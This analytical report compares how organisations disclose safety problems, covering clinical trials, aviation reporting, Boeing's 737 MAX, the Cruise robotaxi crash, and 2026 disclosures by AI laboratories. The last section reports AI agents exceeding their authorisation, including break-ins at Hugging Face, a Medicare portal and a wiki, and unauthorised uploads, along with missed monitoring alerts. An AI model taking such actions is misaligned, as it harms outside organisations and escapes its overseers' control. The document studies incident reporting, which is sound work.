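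The share of missing results has probably fallen, though the newer counts are hard to compare. Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month*, published by the campaign group, cites an October 2023 count in which 77.7% of 19,429 trials complied, a figure that may include late results. In 2026 the FDA reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers about missing results after its analysis found no results for 29.6% of eligible trials, according to Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026). Citeline cautions that the criteria were broad and that a reminder does not necessarily mean a sponsor broke the law. These counts also tend to improve with time because sponsors of older trials have had longer to submit overdue results.

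The earlier formula for when reporting is worthwhile implies that silence becomes less attractive as the chance of discovery rises. The chance that missing trial results will be discovered is close to 100%, yet more than a third of trials lacked results in 2019, because discovery had almost no consequences. Nearly two thirds did have results, even though nobody had ever paid a fine. Many sponsors evidently report for reasons outside the formula, such as habit, professional standards or concern for their reputation.

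### Why one duty is kept better than another

On the only measure available for all three duties, drug makers did best:

| Duty | On time, among datable reports that somebody eventually made | On time, among everything due |
|---|---|---|
| Drug side effects, 2004–2014 | About 90% | Unknown |
| Device events, 2019–2022 | 84% | Unknown |
| Trial results, September 2019 | 64% | 41% |

The unknown entries could be far below the figures beside them. If device makers never report a tenth of the events they should, the 84% falls to about 76%, and if they never report a third, it falls to 56%. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies in which the median under-reporting rate for drug side effects was 94%. That figure includes reactions that doctors and patients never mentioned to anyone, so it doesn't measure how often manufacturers break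 the rule.

The amount of work each report takes may explain the ranking better than fines do. A drug maker passes on a single case that a doctor has often already described, while a trial sponsor has to analyse and enter a whole study, possibly after the staff who ran it have moved on. Fines probably do not explain the ranking. The FDA can fine drug makers and even withdraw a drug's approval, but the Star Tribune reports that it rarely uses such extreme measures, and Everhart's team thought enforcement against device makers was also too weak.

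Differences among trial sponsors support this explanation. After adjustment for other features of the trials, companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time compared with universities and other non-commercial sponsors. Sponsors with the most registered trials had nearly 12 times the odds of those with the fewest. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest rate, with 31.4% reported on time. The better record of companies suggests that commercial pressure is not the main cause of lateness. Companies probably did better because large ones employ people whose job is to meet such deadlines.

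But once a trial was overdue, a company was more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported. A company with a compliance department seldom misses a deadline by accident, so its missing results may more often be ones it would rather not publish, whereas a university may just be disorganised and report later. DeVito and colleagues did not test this explanation, and some of the companies may instead have abandoned the product or closed.

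Lateness also depends on how much judgement the reporting rule requires. A drug maker can compare a side effect with the label, whereas Philips could tell itself for years that black dust was not a reportable malfunction. The form required by the American state AI laws is short and easy to file, but their definition of an incident leaves more to the developer's judgement than the device rule does. The largest AI developers can afford compliance staff and will probably report clear incidents on time, but delay is more likely when it is arguable whether an incident must be reported.

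## Aviation: why pilots report and why Boeing did not

Supporters of self-reporting often cite aviation, where pilots, mechanics and controllers voluntarily send about 100,000 reports of errors and hazards a year to a US government programme. But those reports come from individuals, and Boeing, a company with far more to lose from a report, kept quiet about two problems with its 737 MAX until after one of the planes crashed.

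### Reports that go to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning anyone else's, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

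The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and certifies aircraft, set up a reporting programme in 1975. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, explains that the FAA recognised its power to punish would discourage people from reporting. The FAA therefore asked NASA to receive the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

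Suppose a pilot flies through an altitude that a controller told her to hold. She sends NASA a form describing the error, and NASA stamps the part that has her name on it and returns it to her as a receipt. NASA bars its analysts from also working for the FAA or an airline. They remove anything that could identify her and later destroy the original. The FAA may not ask for the report or use it against her.

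The FAA may still learn of the error some other way, perhaps from radar, and find that she broke a rule. Her receipt then spares her a fine or a suspension if she meets four conditions, which FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out:

- She did not break the rule deliberately.
- The event involved no crime or accident, and did not show that she is unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the past five years.
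- She sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

The FAA can record a finding of a violation even when it waives the penalty, so a pilot can in effect use the waiver only once in five years. NASA also passes on reports of accidents and crimes with the names attached.

Filling out the form takes this pilot about half an hour, so by the earlier formula she should report even if there is only a small chance that radar caught her. Many people who file reports have no mistake of their own to admit, because they are describing a badly lit runway or a misleading chart.

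### What the reports changed

The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 106,087 in all of 2023. Its all-time total has since passed 2.3 million. Pilots sent 69% of the reports in February 2026.

When a report points to a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it but cannot order them to act. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists 1,556 alerts between 2014 and 2023, or about one for every 600 reports, and gives three of the replies. Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge and move a painted marking that was hard to see in bad weather. The FAA agreed to correct a chart that disagreed with the one its controllers used. Charlotte airport replied that it already knew of the problem, which a controller had caused by giving a wrong instruction.

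NASA also claims considerable influence on the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans unnecessary cockpit activity during critical phases of flight. These are NASA's own examples, and regulators had other reasons for such a rule, including accident investigations. The small corrections are better evidence because each followed a particular alert. NASA concedes that the number of accidents it has prevented is "unknowable".

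The reports also cannot show how often things go wrong. The FAA warns against using them to measure trends, because some people have never heard of the system, others have little motive to write, and nobody verifies most of the accounts. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, presumably because the pandemic grounded many flights. In 2023 NASA called a 52% rise since 2020 a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. But the 2023 total was slightly below the 2019 total, so the rise may mostly reflect the return of traffic. Airlines can also forward reports from their internal systems, which raises the count even if nobody has become more candid.

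Fifty years of reports therefore show that people will admit many mistakes when doing so harms them very little, but we can't tell from the reports what share of their mistakes people admit.

### The European rule

European Union Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, makes reporting compulsory and also protects the people who report. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and people who design or build aircraft must report listed kinds of dangerous event within 72 hours. Their employer then has another 72 hours to inform the authority, and normally three months to send its final analysis.

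In return, governments may not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach that they learned of only through the report, though national criminal law still applies. Employers may not punish the reporter either. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of an obvious risk.

Reporting protects a European pilot less than an American one if the authority discovers her error independently, because the European protection depends on her report being the only source. Her report also normally goes to her employer first, while an American pilot's goes to NASA, which has no stake in the contents. But European law requires her to report any listed event, and her airline must do the same once it knows.

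### A warning light that did not work

The 737 MAX entered service in May 2017. Two sensors on its nose measure the angle at which the wings meet the air, and an alert in the cockpit is supposed to light up when their readings differ. Boeing had promised the alert on every aircraft, but because of a software error it worked only if the airline had bought an optional display, which fewer than 20% of the aircraft had.

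House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, gives the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2017 | Boeing discovers the error |
| September 2017 | Boeing decides to postpone the repair until 2020, when it plans to update the software for a new version of the MAX |
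| October 2017 | An employee writes that pilots need a bulletin about "what they may be missing"; Boeing later drafts a notice to airlines but never sends it |
| August 2018 | Boeing gives Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, a manual that describes a working alert |
| 29 October 2018 | A Lion Air MAX without a working alert crashes and kills 189 people |
| After the crash | Boeing tells the FAA |

By then about 200 aircraft were flying with an alert that did not work. An FAA official told Reuters that Boeing had waited 13 months, according to Insurance Journal (2019). The committee's dates put the delay closer to 15 months.

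In a statement reprinted by ASDNews (2019), Boeing said its experts had followed the standard process and concluded that the missing alert did not affect safety, because pilots fly by other instruments. It added that senior leaders learned of the problem only after the crash. A second internal review in December 2018 reached the same conclusion about safety.

The FAA agreed that its safety rules did not require the alert. But the alert was part of the design the agency had approved, so Boeing had to deliver every aircraft with the alert working. The FAA also said that telling the airlines earlier would have helped reduce or eliminate confusion, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing Held Off for Months on Disclosing Faulty Alert on 737 Max* (2019).

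Boeing's explanation accounts better for postponing the repair than for not telling airlines and the FAA about the problem. The notice to airlines was already written and would have cost almost nothing to send. Telling the FAA might have cost much more, because if the agency had insisted on the approved design, Boeing might have had to hold back new aircraft until it had repaired the software. No document the committee published shows anyone at Boeing making that calculation, and an organisation can also lose track of a notice that nobody thinks is urgent.

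The day before the crash, a faulty sensor had caused trouble on another flight of the same aircraft. The alert might have exposed the fault, and the committee counted the missing alert as one of three lost chances to catch it.

### Software that the manual left out

The faulty sensor was deadly because MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it in the Lion Air crash and again in March 2019 on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people.

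Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare, high-speed conditions. On 30 March 2016 managers approved a version that also worked at lower speeds. A few hours later Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to let the company delete MCAS from the pilots' manual. He wrote that it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", and the FAA approved the deletion. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence showing whether anyone had told Forkner about the new version.

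Boeing later admitted that Forkner and a second technical pilot learned of MCAS's wider role in November 2016 and kept it from the FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed. Those officials published their decision in July 2017 without mentioning MCAS and required no simulator training.

Boeing had a large financial stake in that decision. It had sold the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly after a short computer course, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. House Democrats also wrote in their committee report that every Boeing employee on the programme could see the pressure to stay on schedule, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The committee's Republicans called the report "partisan", but much of its evidence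 comes from Boeing's own records and managers. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told committee staff that he received a bonus in Boeing shares after the first flight. The report describes the bonus as partly a reward for keeping the programme on schedule.

Boeing also appears not to have told the FAA that if a pilot took more than 10 seconds to react to an MCAS fault, the result could be "catastrophic". Its internal documents recorded this from 2015, but the company could find no record of having shared them with the agency. Teal approved MCAS without knowing about the 10-second finding, or that the system relied on one sensor and could activate repeatedly. Executives can't report facts they don't know, so it is hard to hold them responsible for staying silent.

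### How the prosecution ended

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States and agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company complied with their agreement. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, made up of $1.77 billion for its airline customers, $500 million for the victims' families and a fine of $243.6 million. The department attributed the deception to the two technical pilots and said that senior management had not facilitated it. It prosecuted only Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. His lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers withheld information from him and that he was a scapegoat.

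The agreement had two days left in January 2024 when a panel blew off a MAX in flight. The department decided that Boeing had broken its promises on compliance, and the company agreed to plead guilty. A judge rejected that deal in December 2024. In May 2025 the two sides agreed to a new deal without a guilty plea. Boeing would pay or invest a further $1.1 billion, including a second fine of $243.6 million. Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025. He wrote that he disagreed with the decision to drop it but lacked the authority to refuse.

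The fine matched Boeing's estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training. If Boeing would have had to pay for the training anyway once the FAA found out, the two fines together still made silence cheaper than disclosure whenever the chance of discovery was below about one in three. The crashes cost Boeing far more than the fines did, partly because they led to a worldwide grounding that lasted 20 months in the United States. Those losses came from the accidents, and if no MAX had crashed, the silence might have cost Boeing very little.

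### The same profession, two kinds of report

Forkner was a pilot, so a difference in professional values cannot easily explain why pilots report and Boeing's technical pilots did not. The two groups' circumstances differed in at least three ways.

One difference is that a pilot who admits to a missed altitude costs her airline little and may avoid a suspension, while a Boeing technical pilot who told the FAA about MCAS could have cost his employer hundreds of millions of dollars and gained nothing for himself. Leniency would have changed little, because the expense would have come from training pilots, not from a penalty.

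Pilots also report to a body that cannot punish them or ground an aircraft, whereas Boeing had to report to the FAA, which could do both. A neutral recipient would not have removed this risk for Boeing, because a useful report had to identify the MAX, and the FAA would have had to act on it.

The last difference is delegated oversight. Airline pilots don't certify the aircraft they report problems with, but the FAA lets some Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, do certification work on its behalf. In 2017, one of them agreed that the repair to the alert could wait. A Boeing employee acting for the FAA therefore knew about the fault more than a year before the FAA itself did.

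An AI company reporting on its flagship model is in Boeing's position. The report could delay its main product, it goes to an authority that can fine the company, and the company's own staff run the tests and judge the results. State AI laws leave even more to the developer than the FAA left to Boeing, since they don't require any agency to approve the model.

The engineer who notices an altered safety log is more like the airline pilot. She could describe a near miss without confessing to anything, and a neutral body could then warn other laboratories. No airline could give TWA's pilots such a warning in 1974. But removing her name from the report would protect her less than it protects a pilot, because perhaps six people saw the log, while thousands of pilots could have written a given report about a confusing chart. The government also can't offer to spare her licence, because she doesn't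 have one. The threat to her comes from her employer, so she would need something closer to the European ban on retaliation, or a whistleblower's reward large enough to make up for a lost career.

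## The Cruise robotaxi: a report that left out the main fact

Boeing did not tell the FAA about its faulty alert for more than a year. Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), reported the worst crash in its history within 18 hours. But the report left out the most damaging thing the car had done, and a regulator that checked only for late or missing reports would have missed the omission.

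### The crash-reporting order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, does not approve self-driving cars before they go on the road, but since June 2021 it has required their makers and operators to report crashes under a standing general order. NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise summarises the version that applied in October 2023. A company had to report a serious crash within one calendar day of learning of it and send an update on the tenth day. If it learned anything materially new, it had to report again by the middle of the following month. On the form, NHTSA asked for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

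The order did not require a company to stop driving after a crash. In California, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, had the power to require that.

### What Cruise knew by the next morning

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran her over and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries, and the Nissan driver fled.

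The law firm Quinn Emanuel later reviewed more than 205,000 documents for Cruise and GM and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors. Its report, published by Cruise (2024), reconstructs the next day almost minute by minute. At 3:45 a.m. Matthew Wood, the company's director of systems integrity, wrote in a chat channel with 77 members that the car seemed to have moved with the woman underneath. Staff discussed this at a 6:00 a.m. meeting of more than 100 people, and senior leaders did so at 6:45. By then the channel also had a link to a 45-second video of the dragging.

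### A video instead of an explanation

Cruise's staff planned to play this video to officials and then wait for questions, reasoning that "the video speaks for itself". They knew the hardest question would be about the car's second movement, which they called the "biggest issue candidly" in notes preparing for the NHTSA meeting.

When Wood played the video for NHTSA at 10:30 a.m., his home internet connection kept failing, and the picture cut out before the car moved again. Nobody told the officials what they had missed. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m.

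At the DMV's meeting an hour after NHTSA's, Wood had connection problems again. The DMV says the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff there thought they had shown the full video, but one agreed with the DMV, and an examination of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Nobody at the meeting mentioned the dragging.

At 3:30 p.m. Cruise showed the video to the city's transport, police and fire officials, and this time the engineer's home internet connection held. The officials noticed the second movement, had the video replayed several times, and asked whether the car had driven with the woman under it. Cruise's staff answered honestly that it had, but the officials knew to ask only because the video had played properly.

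### Three reports, all filed on time

A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the one-day report. He sent it to three colleagues for approval, including the deputy general counsel, who, according to the meeting notes, thought the second movement was the biggest issue. A lawyer asked for small changes, and the description of the Nissan "launching" the pedestrian was changed to "deflecting" her. Nobody discussed adding the dragging. Cruise filed the report at 2:37 p.m., about an hour after sending NHTSA the video.

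For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news about the crash, and in particular about the pedestrian. One of them answered "Unfortunately no", meaning he had heard nothing about her condition. The paralegal thought he meant there was no news about the crash either, and reported that there were no updates. No lawyer appears to have read the report before the paralegal filed it.

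The dragging first appeared in the third report, on 3 November, after GM had pressed for it. One of Cruise's lawyers still thought it unnecessary. Some staff had believed the form covered only the collision itself, although its wording includes "post-crash". Cruise later reviewed its older reports and added missing details to four more, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. The omission therefore probably had causes beyond the chaos of one day.

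An incomplete report can be harder to catch than a missing one. If a company reports nothing, a police record or a newspaper story may alert the regulator. If the company files an incomplete report, the regulator has to know something about the event already to notice the omission. NHTSA says it discovered the omission by watching the video, which it had asked Cruise to provide. The DMV heard about the second movement from another government agency. The public learned of it on 6 October, when Forbes quoted a city politician. Until then, reporters had only Cruise's statement that the car stopped immediately after hitting the woman. On 3 October, press staff kept giving out that statement for hours after the company knew it was false.

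California's short incident form for AI developers has the same weakness, because companies do not have to include the logs an official would need to check their report. If the law required them to attach the original logs, the state would have evidence similar to NHTSA's video.

### Bad judgement or a plan to deceive

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and a basic misunderstanding of what the company owed the government and the public. No single person was responsible for making sure regulators had all the facts. Some of the staff who briefed officials had not seen the full video.

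The firm also described Cruise as fixated on the press. The fire department's first statement did not mention the Nissan, and early news stories blamed Cruise alone. The company was trying to expand in San Francisco, and the crash brought it more coverage than any earlier incident. "We are under siege," one executive wrote that night. Cruise was right that another driver had caused the crash, and this was an important correction to make. But its staff focused on it so completely that they treated the car's own mistake as a separate matter, to discuss if somebody raised it.

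The evidence did not establish that anyone had set out to mislead regulators. Quinn Emanuel's main argument is that a company trying to hide the dragging would hardly have sent NHTSA the full video that same day, or played it repeatedly to city officials. However, in mostly second-hand accounts, employees recalled hearing that colleagues were relieved the DMV had not noticed, and one remembered the phrase "we dodged a bullet".

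Cruise paid for the investigation (Welch, 2024, *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*), and the firm that conducted it did not interview any regulators. But the report includes much of the evidence against Cruise, so it does not read like a whitewash.

Ten months later, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence the investigation", according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, a news release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years if the company paid $500,000, cooperated and set up a compliance programme. The reasons they gave for the lenient terms included Cruise's decision to publish the law firm's findings.

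The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A company can intend to influence an investigation without planning to hide a fact, and the law firm said only that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not prove such a plan. The admission was also part of a deal, so no court tested who had intended what. The documents fit a middle conclusion, that probably nobody planned to conceal the dragging, but several people realised that officials might have missed it and did not correct them.

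Cruise's conduct may be common among companies. The engineer Dan Luu, who published a condensed version of the report, considers it normal in the technology industry and thinks Cruise was probably more open than most large technology companies. That is one person's opinion, but AI developers recruit from the same industry.

### The fines and the permit

| Date | Consequence | Fine |
|---|---|---|
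| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits | None |
| November 2023 | Cruise recalls 950 cars, having paused driverless service everywhere | None |
| December 2023 | Cruise cuts 24% of its staff | None |
| June 2024 | Penalty from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | Consent order with NHTSA, with two years of extra oversight | $1.5 million |
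| November 2024 | Deferred prosecution agreement | $500,000 |
| December 2024 | GM stops funding robotaxis | None |

The three fines totaled about $2.1 million. After the suspension and the pause, GM recorded nearly $500 million in restructuring charges for Cruise at the end of 2023 alone, more than 200 times as much. It had put more than $10 billion into Cruise by the time it gave up on robotaxis. GM attributed that decision to the cost of building up the business and to growing competition, so the suspension was only part of the cause. But even if the suspension accounted for just 1% of the $10 billion, it cost GM almost 50 times as much as the fines. NHTSA eventually closed its investigation into the cars' safety because no Cruise cars were left on public roads.

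The suspension was also much faster than the fines. It took effect 22 days after the crash, while NHTSA's penalty took almost a year.

The effect of Cruise's silence on the suspension is harder to judge. The DMV gave two grounds, that the car had behaved dangerously and that Cruise had failed to disclose this. The first would have applied even if Cruise had been open. Still, the DMV had had the full video for 11 days when it acted, and the day before the suspension a consultant told Cruise that officials were angry because they did not believe they had seen the whole video on 3 October. If Cruise had given a frank account that day, the suspension might have been shorter, or Cruise might have arranged a pause itself.

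At a meeting of senior leaders on 3 October, safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet until the cars could better detect people lying close to or under them. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify doing so, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The cars kept driving in San Francisco for three more weeks. Cruise then developed a software update that, it told NHTSA, would have kept the car still after the collision.

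The DMV could act quickly because Cruise needed its permission to operate. The American state AI laws give officials no similar permit to revoke, and a permit system, like an automatic pause, could discourage honest reports. A regulator could reduce that problem by announcing in advance that it will suspend a company that conceals a finding for much longer than one that reports the same finding honestly. The DMV did not say how much weight it gave each of the two grounds in its order, so other robotaxi companies could not tell from the order how much Cruise would have gained by being candid.

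### The order since 2025

In late 2024 Donald Trump's transition team recommended abolishing the crash-reporting programme, according to a Reuters story cited in Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* (2025). NHTSA kept the programme but relaxed its rules. *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, allows five days for the first report on a serious crash and drops the automatic update on the tenth day. Makers of driver-assistance systems, which need a human to keep watching the road, no longer have to report a crash merely because a vehicle needed towing. Consumer Reports objected that the changes did not meaningfully address under-reporting.

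Cruise already knew the facts when it filed its first report after one day, but it left them out then and again in its ten-day update. A longer deadline, which gives a company time to learn the facts, would not have addressed that. The old requirement to update the report after ten days did at least make someone look at it a second time.

The order is stricter than the AI laws about what counts as notice. A company has notice of a crash as soon as it receives the relevant facts or allegations from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified them.

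The maximum fine is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series. A single violation would take nearly 14 years to reach that cap. Cruise's first report stayed incomplete for 31 days and its second for about 24. If each counts as one continuing violation, the full daily fine for both would come to about $1.5 million, almost exactly what Cruise paid. NHTSA was therefore not especially lenient by the order's scale. Fines at this daily rate stay small when a company corrects its report within a month.

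Some companies also misclassified driver assistance as self-driving, or the reverse, in earlier reports. As of June 2026, NHTSA was still working with them to correct those reports.

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla, which had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection and said it had fixed it. NHTSA could see the delay because each report includes the date of the crash, but checking dates would not have exposed Cruise's omission. If Tesla's explanation is right, the failure came at detection, the first of the five steps, because the company did not know what its cars had recorded. The data problem would not excuse a late report of any crash Tesla had already heard about from a customer, the police or the press.

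## What the AI laboratories reported in 2026, and when

A federal order gave Cruise one day to report a serious crash. AI laboratories had much more freedom over reporting in 2026, when their own systems began to enter places without permission. Most of the cases involved agents, which are models that work through long tasks on their own using software tools. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, accounts for most of the incidents below, but Anthropic and Meta also disclosed some. A dash marks a step without a confirmed date.

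| Incident | Company finds it | Those affected hear | An authority hears | The public hears | Who revealed it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July | 20 July, after earlier warnings | Hugging Face noticed the break-in itself and learned who was behind it by 21 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 16 July | The victim |
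| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare statistics portal, 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September (the victim was a government agency) | By 13 October | OpenAI, in an email to the agency |
| OpenAI agents take over DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, 11 May to 2 July | Some weeks before September | — | By 7 September (European Commission) | 4 September | Outside researchers |
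| OpenAI agents behave unexpectedly on two US government agencies' websites | During a review of old logs | — | — | Late September | OpenAI |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations, from April | — | — | — | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta models break into outside systems during testing | — | — | — | August | Meta |
| Six smaller cases at OpenAI, the earliest in October 2025 | — | — | — | 16 September | OpenAI |

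The Medicare dates are in Australian time and come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. That article draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November at a senator's request. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions Meta's disclosure.

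### Two warnings before Hugging Face

OpenAI had reason to investigate well before 20 July. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised a second alert, and the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face began around 9 July, according to an early timeline in Fortune (2026), and ended on 13 July.

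Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had by then told law enforcement about the break-in, without knowing who was responsible. Fortune (2026) reports what happened next. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had touched OpenAI's data. On 19 July another internal alert went off. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that the attacker was its own agents, and it said so publicly the next day.

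Whether this was fast depends on when OpenAI "discovered" the incident. It took one day from 20 July, but 24 days from the alert of 27 June. If California's 15-day limit had applied, the deadline would have been 4 August counting from 20 July, or 12 July counting from the June alert, while the attack was still going on. A 72-hour limit counted from the June alert would have expired on 30 June, more than a week before the attack began. The June deadlines are hard to justify, because an alert about a test environment is not yet a break-in at another company. But they show how much extra time a developer could gain if a legislature doesn't define when the reporting period starts.

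A week after its first statement, OpenAI (2026) added that its models had also used accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it was notifying the account owners directly. On 26 August it published a technical report, in which it conceded that in hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Cruise was much less forthcoming in its updates to its regulator.

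METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, published their own investigation in August, within limits set by OpenAI. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and that they agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. They could therefore establish much about what the agents did, but not what OpenAI's staff knew in May or why nobody stopped the evaluation in June.

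### An email at 2:42 a.m.

The agent in the Medicare case was researching medical spending when it got into a portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found this only when it reviewed old records after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened.

OpenAI then waited at least another 29 days. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff opened the email about a day and a half later, during a daily check of the inbox. They took until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline. The Prime Minister's office heard about the vulnerability on 19 September.

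So the Australian government itself lost nine days. A call to somebody senior would probably have saved some of that time, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised both the delay and the way notice was given. But the message did reach the right agency, which rated the incident's impact "low". NIH was similarly inattentive to EcoHealth's reports.

The documents also show that the recipient of a report may want secrecy more than the company does. On 18 September an aide to the responsible minister worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. The agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything unless both sides agreed.

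### The wiki that OpenAI did not mention

DseWiki had received about 20 edits in the ten years before OpenAI's agents found it. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that four outside researchers, who published their findings on 4 September, counted 14,666 changes to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents. The wiki's edit history still held the deleted pages, so the researchers could detect and count the changes independently of OpenAI.

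The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters had reported that the company's leaders knew about it for weeks. OpenAI said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting models that misbehave without doing measurable damage. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI had signed one standard, the European Code of Practice, but says that a dormant wiki full of agents' messages fits none of the Code's categories cleanly. That is a fair defence against a charge of breaking the rules, but it does not explain why OpenAI needed a standard before it could mention an episode it knew about, when it was already publishing reports about a related one.

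### Six days, twelve days, or longer

OpenAI announced a general disclosure policy on 16 September. Asianet Newsable, citing a report by Axios, says that under the policy any employee can flag a suspected incident, which the safety and alignment teams then place in one of three tracks. OpenAI publishes cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within twelve if they need a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation can take longer, particularly if they involve a third party.

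The policy covers far more than any American state law. An incident qualifies if a model acts without authorisation, tries to evade oversight or coordinates with other AI systems without approval. It need not have caused harm or be part of a pattern, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The altered safety log in the earlier example would clearly qualify. The reports are also public, whereas those under SB 53 are confidential.

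OpenAI published six reports with the policy. In one case, a model uploaded a file to the internet so it could cite the file in its answer. According to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026), two of the cases dated from May and the oldest from the previous October, so the public learned of the oldest more than ten months after it happened. Outsiders would probably never have discovered most of these incidents, and no law clearly required OpenAI to reveal them. These disclosures therefore count more in the company's favour than admitting to a break-in that the victim has already announced.

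The deadlines are strictest for the incidents that matter least to anyone outside the company. The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents both involved third parties, so both would probably have gone into the slow track. The minister's aide read about the new policy two days after its announcement and asked which track the Medicare breach belonged to, but the agency's security chief did not know. A victim may need to repair its systems before attackers read about them, which is a decent reason to delay publication but does not justify a delay in telling the victim.

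The limits also have no effect on an incident that nobody flags, and OpenAI's own teams choose the track. The company said the six reports did not indicate how often its models behave in these ways. Like the reports pilots send to NASA, they show only what kinds of things go wrong.

### Why OpenAI would not name a deadline

The more important question was how soon OpenAI would tell governments about an incident. K. Shanmugam, Singapore's home affairs minister, said on 13 October that his country and others had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. Two days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, answered that the company would contact an affected organisation as soon as it was confident it had identified an incident. He did not commit to a number of days, and said he was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one.

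The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency* reports that Lehane gave two main reasons. The first was that the retrospective review covered 50 petabytes of data, in which AI systems flagged material for people to examine. The second was that some governments prefer a careful analysis, while others want to hear as soon as the company knows anything. He also admitted that OpenAI should have been a lot faster with Australia.

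The size of the review may well explain why OpenAI took 54 days to find the Medicare breach, but not why it took another 29 days to send a notice after the security team found the breach on 12 August. A 15-day limit would have required a notice by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent one. The team may have been handling dozens of cases at once, or may have wanted to rule out that the agent had read patients' records. In either case, OpenAI should still have sent a notice, even an incomplete one.

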